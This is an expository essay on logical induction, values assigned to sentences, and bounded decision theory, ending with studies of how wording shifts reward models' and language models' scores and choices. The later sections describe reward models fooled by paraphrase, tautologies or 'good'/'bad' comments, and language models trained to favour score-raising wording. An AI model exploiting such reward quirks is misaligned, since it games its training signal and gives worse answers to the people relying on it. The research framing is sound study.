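Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy the criterion. In the simplest case, a market has one sentence and one trader, who buys below 70 cents and sells above that price. If the price is set at exactly 70 cents, the trader does nothing and so can't gain. A trader who buys at every price can't profit if the price is set at $1, and one who sells at every price can't profit if it is set at $0.

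With many sentences, a trader's orders for one may depend on the prices of the others. Suitable prices still exist because, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous way of moving the points of a solid cube within the cube leaves at least one point where it was. The program tries lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. The trader's total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1.

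The program deals with every efficiently computable trader at once by combining them into a single trader. It lists them, lets the kth one join on day k, and makes a version of each for every whole-dollar budget, reducing a version's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. The version of trader k with a budget of b dollars trades at 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ of its normal size, so all the versions together can never lose more than $2. If any original trader could exploit the market, one of its versions could too, and the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gain. But the program sets its prices so that the combined trader never gains more than $1, so no original trader can exploit the market.

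### How the prices develop

Each theorem about logical inductors is proved by describing a trader who would exploit any market that lacked the property in question. *Convergence* means that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If the price of F kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

The limits are also *coherent*, meaning they obey the laws of probability. The prices of theorems approach 1, the prices of refutable sentences approach 0, and the limit for "X or Y" is the sum of the limits for X and Y when X and Y are provably incompatible. Provably equivalent sentences therefore have the same limit. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 was already coherent in the limit, and that their main advance concerns how early the prices become reasonable.

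Suppose that a known program produces a new table for the driver every day, with n addresses on day n, and let Fₙ and Gₙ be the sentences about that day's shortest round. Suppose also that Fₙ and Gₙ are equivalent every day, though nobody has a general proof of this. Proving a single case by checking every order could take far longer than n days, but a program can quickly write down "Fₙ if and only if Gₙ". A theorem called *provability induction* applies to patterns of this kind. If an efficient program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1. The market therefore eventually assigns each day's equivalence a probability near 1 on the day itself, long before the deductive process proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

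A more general theorem, *affine coherence*, covers relations between prices. Fₙ and Gₙ are either both true or both false, so the difference between their prices on day n approaches zero. Both prices can still stay around 0.4 if no one can predict which rounds avoid the bridge.

When there is no such pattern to find, the prices approach the right frequency. For example, a sequence of sentences might say that ever more remote digits of pi are 7. If no efficient method, including one that uses the market's prices, can pick out some of these sentences as more likely to be true than the rest, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. This is the sensible price for someone holding a ticket that pays out if a remote digit is 7.

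### The value of an unproved sentence

To derive values from these prices, we also need something the driver cares about. Let U be her satisfaction with the day's work, from 0 to 10, and suppose it depends only on the length of the shortest round. The table then determines U, but she doesn't know what it is. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a quantity a *logically uncertain variable*, a formula that provably picks out exactly one number. Another example is the variable that equals 1 if there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, and 0 otherwise. Their definition of expectations covers variables between 0 and 1, but it extends easily to any limited range.

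We calculate the expectation Eₙ(U) from the prices of sentences such as "U is above 6". We divide the range from 0 to 10 into equal steps, add up the prices of "U is above 0", "U is above 2" and so on, and multiply the total by the width of a step. On day n there are n steps. This method keeps the expectation between 0 and 10. If we instead multiplied each possible value by its own price and added the results, the expectation could be greater than 10, because several values might have high prices before the market's prices reflect that U has only one value.

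We can now define the value of F on day n as the expected utility counted only where F holds, divided by the price of F:

Vₙ(F) = Eₙ(U if F is true, and 0 otherwise) / Pₙ(F)

This has the same form as the quotient ν(A)/P(A) in Bolker's theorem. The 0 only leaves the cases where F is false out of the sum, and doesn't mean that those cases would be bad.

Suppose that on some day F costs 0.5 and G costs 0.4, and that with five steps the market has these prices:

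| Threshold | "F, and U is above the threshold" | "G, and U is above the threshold" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Each step is 2 wide, so the expected utility counted where F holds is 4, and the expected utility counted where G holds is 2. The value of F is therefore 4/0.5 = 8, and the value of G is 2/0.4 = 5.

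The gap of 3 is belief-based, because both calculations use the same U, and "F but not G" and "G but not F" both have prices above zero. The value of "F and G" shows what the driver would think if she took the equivalence for granted. If "F and G" has a price of 0.2 and the cases where it holds contribute 1.4 to expected utility, then she would value both F and G at 1.4/0.2 = 7. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom produces another logical inductor, for the theory with that axiom added. But the driver's value after a proof may differ from 7, because by then she may have learned other things about the round.

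### When the gap has to close

For a single pair of equivalent sentences that the axioms can't refute, the gap eventually closes. By another of the theorems, the limiting price of such a sentence is above zero. The expectations also converge to the same limits for F as for G, so both values approach the same number. In the limit, the values obey the averaging rule, and the value of every tautology is the limiting expectation of U. If a logical inductor has a single U, its differences in value therefore come only from its beliefs.

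This is less informative than it sounds when a long enough computation would settle the question, as it would for the driver. If the shortest round does avoid the bridge, the price of F approaches 1 and its value approaches the actual value of U, perhaps 6. The value of every other theorem approaches the same number, whatever the theorem is about. If the shortest round crosses the bridge, the price of F approaches zero, and its value is a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero, which need not converge. So the driver can hope for some answers more than others only while the questions are open, and theorems about the limit don't determine what she should hope for in the meantime.

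The theorems about daily patterns are more useful here. The gap between the two values can be written as

Vₙ(F) − Vₙ(G) = [a − b − Vₙ(G) · (p − q)] / p

where a and b are the expected utilities counted where F holds and where G holds, and p and q are the prices of F and G. In the example this is (4 − 2 − 5 × 0.1)/0.5 = 3. Affine coherence has a counterpart for expectations, so if the driver receives a new table every day, both a − b and p − q approach zero for that day's pair of sentences. If the prices also stay above some fixed positive number, such as 0.1, the gap between the values approaches zero as well. It does so even if proving each day's equivalence would take centuries. I think this is the strongest result that logical induction offers a theory of preference, because it brings the values of equivalent sentences together without waiting for proofs.

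But this is not guaranteed if the prices have no such floor. Suppose that Fₙ and Gₙ both have price 1/2ⁿ on day n, while the expected utilities are 8/2ⁿ and 5/2ⁿ. The prices are equal and the difference between the expectations, 3/2ⁿ, approaches zero, as the theorems about differences require, but the values are still 8 and 5 every day.

Even on a single day, a small error in a low price can have a large effect. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that prices "A and B" at 0.12 and B at 0.01, because its prices don't yet reflect how "and" works for these sentences. The probability of A given B would then be 1,200%, so they cap conditional probabilities at 100%. We could likewise cap the driver's values at 10, but this would remove only the impossible values, not the misleading ones. We could also refuse to value any sentence priced below, say, 0.01. But then she couldn't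 say how bad it would be if the shortest round took all night, and unlikely disasters are among the things people most need to evaluate.

### No deadline and no fast algorithm

When the theorems do guarantee that a gap will close, they don't bound how long it will take. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. For example, we could set every price on day 23 to zero, and every value on that day would be 0/0. The criterion therefore doesn't rule out values of 8 and 5 for equivalent sentences today, or for the next million days.

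*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements a program hasn't yet proved or disproved. It suggests applying the method to the sentence that another program will cooperate. But a program that has to respond today needs a probability that is already reasonable, which a guarantee about the limit doesn't provide.

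The algorithm is also extremely slow. Each day it tries one list of prices after another and checks each list against every combination of truth and falsity for the sentences being traded. Each extra sentence doubles the number of combinations, and the number of traders grows every day. An ordinary route-planning program could find the driver's shortest round through 20 addresses in seconds, so she would do better to compute the answer than to run a market in it. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm is impractical and inefficient. A defender can reply that the criterion is a standard for judging reasoners, not a procedure for people to follow. That is a fair reply about speed, but a standard that allows any prices for the next million days gives little basis for criticising anyone's values now.

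Faster computers would not remove the need to approximate. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine whether a probability function can cover a language that includes arithmetic and still be computable. They begin with Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, which gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. It also includes *Gaifman's condition*, on which the probability of "Some number has the property" is the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers has it. No formula of arithmetic can define such a function, because it would also define which sentences of arithmetic are true, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Since arithmetic can define every computable function, no program can compute these probabilities either. Mercier and colleagues then relax the framework so that it depends on what the axioms prove. Some probability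 functions become definable, but they still aren't computable. This is compatible with logical induction, whose daily prices are computable and only approach a coherent limit, but it suggests that no algorithm could compute the final values directly.

Logical induction also can't satisfy Gaifman's condition, because no method that a program can approximate satisfies both that condition and coherence in the limit. A logical inductor can therefore confirm case after case of a general claim without the claim's probability approaching 1. For example, it eventually assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction in arithmetic has a proof of fewer than a million symbols, or of any other length that a program can compute. Yet the probability of "Arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1 even in the limit, because the axioms don't prove that sentence.

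Logical uncertainty affects anyone who cares about what happens over an unlimited future. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski considers an agent that gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute the agent's utility from a complete record of its actions, because if the button is never pushed, the program will search the record forever. Demski proposes replacing the utility function with a logically uncertain variable. The agent then needs only an expectation for that variable, which it may update in any way that isn't too easy to exploit. He concedes that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while still believing it will eventually push it.

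A reviewer of the essay replied that Demski had yet to show how the agent would construct its propositions and update their values, or to prove that the resulting theory gives useful guidance. The quotient Vₙ(F) addresses part of this objection by specifying a value for every sentence with a price above zero and a way for that value to change. It doesn't address the rest, because the available theorems establish little about any particular day. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utilities that no program can compute. The driver doesn't need them, since her U depends on a finite table. Her only difficulty is that she has to set off before she has finished the calculation.

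## Whether values on sentences can guide an agent's choices

The delivery driver's values so far concern facts about the shortest round, which she can't change. To set off, she needs values for sentences about what she might do, such as "I start by crossing the bridge", and she needs them this morning. An AI agent that attached value to sentences would be in the same position. A usable theory of its choices would have to meet four conditions:

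1. The agent can compute the values in the time it has.
2. The values rank the acts available to it.
3. The values improve as the agent finds proofs.
4. Rewording an option makes no difference to the choice, unless the wording carries information or has effects of its own.

No agent can always give logically equivalent sentences the same value, because no program can recognise every equivalence. Obeying the laws of probability also takes computation, so *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that we can't expect estimates made with limited resources to obey them. A more reasonable condition lets equivalent sentences differ in value until the agent recognises the equivalence, provided that nobody can exploit the difference without limit. This allows differences that come from the agent's beliefs, but not a preference for one wording over another.

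Some rewordings carry information. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) develops a rule for updating probabilities under which learning that a sentence is true can also change the agent's view of what makes it true. Sentences true in the same worlds may therefore support different updates. For instance, someone who hears "Ann has a British licence or a foreign one" may take the foreign licence more seriously than someone who hears "Ann has a licence". But once the agent has decided how likely each kind of licence is, it has no further reason to value the two sentences differently.

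To rank its acts, an agent also has to know which sentences describe them. Jeffrey called an act a proposition that the agent can make true, but Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, points out that Jeffrey's framework doesn't represent how the agent identifies those propositions. He proposes that an agent takes itself to control a matter if its probabilities for that matter track its desirabilities. The driver controls whether she turns left, because she expects to turn left when that seems better. She doesn't control the rain, because dreading it doesn't make her expect it any less. Herrmann has ideally rational agents in mind. The designers of a program can use a simpler method, which is to list its possible outputs and have it evaluate one fixed sentence for each, such as "This program outputs 1". Rephrasing the program's acts then can't change its choice, although it may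 still miss equivalences when it works out their consequences.

### Demski's case against utility on worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues that a rational agent can manage without assigning utility to worlds. His target is a view he calls *reductive utility*, on which utility is a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. We can set out his argument as three premises:

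1. Utility on complete physical worlds demands too much. If the worlds are arrangements of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to include a way of detecting beauty in quarks.
2. Some reasonable preferences don't correspond to any computable function of worlds.
3. To choose, an agent needs only coherent expectations about the events it can think of, and a way to update them.

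Demski later said that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration and could have made his points separately. Someone can accept the first premise and still want a utility function. The agent could assign utility to coarser descriptions, such as how many people are in good health, and refer to quarks only in its model of physics.

The button example supports the second premise. The agent's utility is 10 if it ever pushes the button and −10 if it never does, and no program can compute that from an endless record of its actions. More generally, a program has to return a value after reading only a finite part of the record, so a computable utility function can't depend much on what happens after that.

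The agent's expectations can be easy to compute all the same. In Demski's example, the agent gives probability 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ to first pushing the button on day t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and probability 1/2 to never pushing it. The probabilities of pushing also add up to 1/2, so its expected utility at the start is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After n days without a push, the probability that it will ever push is

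1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

This probability is 1/3 after one day, 1/5 after two and 1/1,025 after ten, so the expected utility falls to about −3.3, −6 and −9.98. Pushing the button now is worth 10, so the agent pushes it at once and never has to evaluate an endless record.

But these sums are easy only because the probabilities are so simple. The essay's reviewer changed the example. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each bit, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can compute the probability of a push on any given day by running every program short enough to have halted by then. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to any desired accuracy, so the agent can't compute its expected utility even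 on the first day. Demski's example shows that a utility function can be uncomputable when all the expectations an agent needs are computable, but the reviewer asks how often this happens.

Demski's preferred version replaces exact expectations with those of a logical inductor, whose daily prices a program can always compute. This handles the reviewer's example but sacrifices accuracy, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether programs halt. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory also doesn't provide effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

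Expectations can be coherent but inaccurate, and so lead to bad choices. For example, if waiting has some benefit, the agent may put off pushing the button forever. It may always remain confident that it will push the button eventually, because no finite record refutes the sentence "The agent eventually pushes the button", and so a trader who bets against it never collects. Demski accepts that the people who built such a system might strongly object to this behaviour, and he leaves open how they could correct it by feedback.

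### A utility function on computations

The reviewer agrees with Demski that an agent's values shouldn't depend on its current theory of physics. Otherwise it would have to redefine its utility function whenever it discovered a better theory, which AI researchers call an *ontological crisis*. But the reviewer thinks another approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, solves this problem while keeping a utility function.

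The infra-Bayesian part concerns beliefs. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explained that the agent has a set of probability functions instead of one, and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Suppose the driver thinks the probability of a jam on the bridge is between 0.2 and 0.6. If crossing the bridge is worth 10 without a jam and 0 with one, its lowest expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she prefers a detour that is certain to be worth 5. If the right probability is in her set, the expected utility of her choice is at least the minimum she calculated.

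The physicalist part of Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* assigns value to the computations that the universe runs, not to physical states themselves. Each of the agent's hypotheses links the outputs of programs to the state of the physical world, and different hypotheses can describe that world in different terms. The agent then uses a mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* to work out which programs are running. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1. If a lamp would be red after 0 and green after 1, the lamp's color reveals the output, so the program must be running. If the lamp would look the same either way, the program may not be running. In an intermediate case, the lamp would be red with probability 0.7 after 0 and 0.2 after 1, and green otherwise. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.5.

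An agent that wants diamonds can value computations that simulate the physics in which its designers defined "diamond". If it later replaces that physics with a better theory, it has to work out again which computations are running, but its utility function stays the same. An agent can therefore accept Demski's first premise and still have a utility function, though not of the kind he was attacking.

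This theory also allows for logical uncertainty, because it starts with every way of assigning outputs to programs, including impossible ones. But Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent can leave out any program whose output it knows how to calculate from the outputs of others. If the agent knows that two programs always give the same output, the universe runs one exactly when it runs the other, so their values can't differ outright.

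The theory's main drawback is its *monotonicity principle*, which says that the agent's utility can't fall when the universe runs more computations. The principle is needed because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal further computations, so the theory never rules out that a given computation is running. For a selfish agent, death must then be the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself must always be welcome. Kosoy and Appel accept that people seem to have preferences that break this principle, since we can imagine worlds that we would call worse than nothing. A self-assessment of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later still called this the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) offers new definitions without the requirement. The original theory also covers only finite sets of programs and states and doesn't guarantee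 how quickly an agent would learn, so it answers Demski's argument better than it helps a designer who needs values computed by a deadline.

### Acts the agent is sure not to take

The obvious rule for choosing with values on sentences is to evaluate one sentence for each act and take the act whose sentence has the highest value. With a logical inductor, the value of "The agent takes the $10" would be the expected utility counted only where the sentence is true, divided by the sentence's price, as in the previous section.

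*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this rule can fail in a very easy problem. Each day, an agent can take $5, for a utility of 0.5, or $10, for a utility of 1. It should learn to take the $10. But suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent's utility will be 0.5 if it takes the $5 and 0 if it takes the $10. The prices follow these bets, so the agent takes the $5. The trader is right about the $5, and its bets about the $10 are void because the agent doesn't take it. The trader loses nothing and can do the same every day, so the agent takes the $5 forever.

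This does not violate the logical induction criterion, because no other trader can profit from a bet that is always void. A low price again makes a quotient unreliable. If "The agent takes the $10" has a price of 0.001, and "The agent takes the $10 and its utility is 1" has a price of 0, then taking the $10 seems worthless, because the second price divided by the first is 0. An error of 0.001 in the second price causes an error of 1 in the value.

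The supposition that the agent takes the $10 is also logically false. The agent is a fixed program, so arithmetic determines what it does in a given problem. If it takes the $5, "The agent takes the $10" contradicts arithmetic just as a wrong digit of pi does. In classical logic, any conditional with a false antecedent is true, including "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing". An agent that chose by searching for proofs of such conditionals might find a proof of this one, take the $5 because of it, and so make it true. Allowing impossible worlds doesn't tell us which conditionals to use, because the agent that takes the $10 has $10 in some of these worlds and nothing in others. We need some reason to give more probability to the worlds where it has $10.

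Sometimes a proof provides that reason. In a comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that the agent would take the $10 if its prices respected propositional logic and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. "If the agent takes the $10, its utility is 1" is easy to prove. Once it was proved, "The agent takes the $10" and "The agent takes the $10 and its utility is 1" would have the same price, and the value of taking the $10 would be 1 as long as that price was above zero. But Eisenstat added that the example stands for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its acts would lead to. The driver can't prove this either when she wonders about a road she never uses.

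Another remedy is for the agent to explore by taking any act whose probability has fallen below some small number, such as 0.01, so that it finds out what the act is worth. In the example it then takes the $10 about 99% of the time. But an agent that makes 10,000 decisions may take about 100 acts that it would otherwise reject, and a single one could be disastrous. The agent could explore less and less often, which researchers have called *density-zero exploration*. If it explored with probability 1/n on its nth decision, it would explore only about ten times in 10,000 decisions. The number of explorations would still grow without limit, however, so the risk of an irreversible disaster would remain.

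Exploring can also mislead an agent. Garrabrant changes the example so that the agent gets a bonus of 100 points times the price of "The agent takes the $5", with each dollar worth one point. An agent that takes the $5 on 99% of days would usually get 5 + 99 = 104 points, while one that takes the $10 on 99% of days would usually get 10 + 1 = 11. But the price is fixed before the agent chooses and doesn't reflect whether today is a day for exploring, so whatever the agent usually does, it finds that taking the $10 brings 5 points more than taking the $5. It therefore learns to take the $10 and loses most of the bonus.

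This resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has predicted your choice and already rewarded you if they expected you to turn down a small, certain prize. Some philosophers would say the agent is right to take the $10, since its choice can't change a price that is already fixed. But the designers would get a worse result than they could have had from an agent that took the $5.

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns commitments that an agent would have wanted to make before it learned something. Suppose that an agent can take $5 or $10, with each dollar worth one point. It knows whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, each with probability one half, but a powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets 100 extra points provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. An agent that takes the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1 averages (5 +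 110)/2 = 57.5 points. But once the agent sees that the bit is 0, it only loses 5 points by taking the $5, so it takes the $10 either way and averages 10 points.

A Bayesian agent can solve this by choosing a whole policy using the probabilities it had before it saw the bit. A logical inductor has no suitable earlier probabilities to use, because its early prices can be arbitrarily unreasonable. The problem also arises outside puzzles about predictors. For example, someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer questions, so that refusing reveals nothing when she does have one. An agent that can't follow such a policy may want to replace its own decision rule, and Garrabrant takes this to be a bad sign for any decision theory.

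### Learning which advice to follow

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids assigning values to acts the agent doesn't take. In each round, the agent faces a finite list of options, which are descriptions in some language. It chooses one, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the agent would have received from any other option.

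The agent takes advice from *hypotheses*. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent *rejects* the hypothesis if the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. A hypothesis for the driver might be a route-planning program that recommends a round and promises 0.8. To count as a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, the agent has to satisfy two conditions:

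- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- *Coverage*: if it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested that hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the results must justify the rejections. More exactly, take the reward minus the promise in each test and add up these differences. At the times when the agent rejects the hypothesis, the total must tend to minus infinity.

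Each condition is easy to meet on its own. An agent could avoid overestimating by always expecting 0, and avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always expecting 1. Together, the conditions require the agent to expect as much as any reliable hypothesis promises and to receive that much.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with digits of pi. In round t, the agent can choose a sure reward xₜ or a bet that pays the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi. One hypothesis recommends the sure reward and promises exactly xₜ. Its total is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often and must eventually estimate at least xₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so its total rises and the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. The agent's estimates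 must therefore approach at least 0.5 or xₜ, whichever is greater, and it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the bet when xₜ is below 0.5 and the sure reward when xₜ is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

In the example of the $5 and the $10, a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 always keeps its promise. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so it learns to take the $10. The theory avoids the problem of the rich trader because hypotheses make promises only about what they recommend, so none can deter the agent from taking the $10 by predicting that it is worthless.

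This result follows from a general theorem. It applies when every round contains an option guaranteed to pay at least some amount, and an efficient program can identify both the option and the amount. The agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of those amounts, so nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that could walk away. The theorem also applies to Newcomb's problem, where turning down the small prize guarantees the large reward if the predictor is reliable, so the agent learns to turn it down.

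A program can satisfy both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than it owns. The agent follows the winner's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, such as 1/(n · i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so does each hypothesis's total allowance, and even an unsuccessful hypothesis can eventually bid again. But the allowances in round n add up to only about 1.64/n, which approaches zero, so the agent's average overestimate does too. The procedure needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses.

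This theory comes closer to meeting the four conditions than maximising expected utility with a logical inductor does. The agent can compute its choices, and it can benefit from new proofs by following hypotheses that use them. Idle rewording can't reduce its average reward below what an efficient hypothesis could reliably obtain. Suppose "the shortest round" and "the round that ends at the school" describe the same round. The driver may never notice, but if both choices bring the same reward, she loses nothing by choosing either. However, the theory gives her only one choice and one estimate for the whole list, so it doesn't rank her acts or value the options she turns down. Its conditions also don't make her estimates in different problems coherent with one another, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified theory could add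 this coherence.

The theory also shares some weaknesses with exploration. A single test can lower a hypothesis's total by at most 1, so an agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis has to keep testing it. If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for driving off the bridge, the agent must sooner or later try it. The theory assumes that the agent survives every test and that the worst reward is 0. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, and Oesterheld and colleagues think that no theory could determine in practice what odds to offer on, say, Goldbach's conjecture.

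The theory takes the rewards as given. It is about getting the highest reward in the current round, so it can't represent someone who cares about an outcome that never shows up in any round's reward. If the agent in the button example received a small reward for each day it waited and nothing for pushing, it would learn to wait forever, because the loss of 10 would never arrive. The theory also allows rewards that depend on wording. Suppose the driving school's customer offers an agent a reward of 1 for each contract that states rule A and 0.5 for each that states rule A*. The agent will learn to choose contracts that state A, and it will be fully rational by the theory's standards, even if she and the agent both know that the two rules are equivalent.

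## Language models and reward models that score text

AI developers already train systems on rewards that depend on wording. A *reward model* is a program that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y) rating the response. Developers use these scores to choose among a language model's answers, or to train the language model to write answers that score higher. Because its input is a string of characters, a reward model is a value function on text, and rewording a response may change its score.

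Developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses in which judges have marked the better one. If the better response scores d points higher, the model gives the judges' choice a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and training raises this probability. A one-point lead gives a probability of about 0.73. The formula does not compare two wordings of the same response, so equivalent wordings score alike only if the model learns this from the examples.

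### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

A language model doesn't output a utility, so researchers infer one from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes as short texts, such as "You receive a kayak", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times. They then fitted a normal distribution to the utility of each outcome, with mean μ and variance v, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

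Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[v(x) + v(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These utilities fitted the larger models better. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. The utilities also came close to following the averaging rule. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the probability-weighted average of the utilities of particular candidates winning. But the fit was only rough and was shown on selected examples, so equivalent sentences could still differ in utility.

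Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on presentation. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed punctuation and capital letters, added typing errors, rephrased the question and relabelled the options. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. However, the correlation across 500 outcomes can be high even if a few change greatly. If rewording moved five outcomes by two standard deviations and left the rest unchanged, the correlation would still be about 0.98. The checks also did not test logical equivalence. One could test it by adding "It is not the case that you do not receive a kayak" to the list and comparing its utility with that of "You receive a kayak".

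### Reward models under paraphrase and added tautologies

A reward model may have good reason to score two equivalent responses differently, because wording can matter to the people who read them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by changing both responses in a pair. If the change makes both equally awkward, the better response should still score higher. The paper applies 28 kinds of change to pairs from an existing test, RewardBench, and uses them to test ten of RewardBench's highest-ranking public models from December 2024.

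In one kind of change, a language model paraphrased the prompt and both responses, so that "live in the ocean" might become "inhabit the sea", with no strict guarantee that the meaning stayed the same. Another kind came closer to logical equivalence by adding five phrases to the end of each text, using either "and true is true" or "and false is not true" for each phrase. Joining a tautology to a statement with "and" produces a logically equivalent statement, although many prompts and some responses are not statements. The table shows how often seven of the models ranked the better response first. The starting figures differ because the two changes were applied to different sets of pairs.

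| Reward model | Before tautologies | After | Before paraphrase | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 91% | 87% | 90% | 76% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 85% | 91% | 75% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 88% | 82% | 85% | 73% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 71% | 83% | 75% | 65% |
| InternLM2-20B | 89% | 87% | 88% | 80% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 85% | 79% | 83% | 68% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 92% | 92% | 82% |

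Adding tautologies mostly lowered accuracy less than paraphrasing did, perhaps because it left the original words in place. QRM's accuracy rose, but it also failed to treat equivalent texts alike, since it must have changed its ranking of at least 12% of the pairs. The other accuracy figures may understate how many rankings changed, because a pair that goes from right to wrong cancels one that goes from wrong to right.

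Computer programs provide a stricter test because two programs can have different text and do exactly the same thing. When Wu and colleagues renamed variables and removed unnecessary spaces, Skywork-Reward-Gemma's accuracy fell from 80% to 62%, while InternLM2's fell only from 96% to 94%. They also added the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the wrong one. Comments don't change what a program does, but InternLM2's accuracy fell to 56% and GRM-Llama3.2-3B's fell from 96% to 10%.

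A language model trained on such scores is much like the trader who could redescribe a contract for free. Training favours whatever raises the score, including wording that doesn't improve the answer. One common method raises the score without further training by generating, say, 64 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, so a worse answer can win because of how it is phrased.

### Framed choices and inconsistent forecasts

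The largest effect of wording on language models' choices comes from an experiment whose two wordings are not quite equivalent. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models, 20 times per wording, to choose A or B in an imaginary vote by all of humanity. In the first wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first wording and 68.8% of responses to the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%.

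The second wording doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie. More importantly, the best choice depends on what other people will do. B is safe if most people choose it, and a voter who assumes that everyone has read the same text may expect more people to choose B when the text mentions everyone surviving. The models' answers could therefore reflect different beliefs about the other voters, which Jeffrey's theory can represent. *Framing Matters* (2026) argues that research on language models often confuses framing with persuasion or a change in the facts, and this experiment shows how easily that can happen.

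Tests that use gain and loss wordings are closer to the human experiments. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models read up to four of seven information cards, then chose between a safe option and a gamble. The study compared how often they chose the safe option when the text described lives saved and when it described lives lost. Of 18 combinations of model and number of cards, only two had a difference within 10 percentage points, ten still showed an effect, and six were inconclusive. For two models, the difference remained between 28 and 66 points. But the study also cites 2026 work by Ge and colleagues, which found that this kind of framing had little effect on reasoning models, those that write out intermediate steps before answering. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

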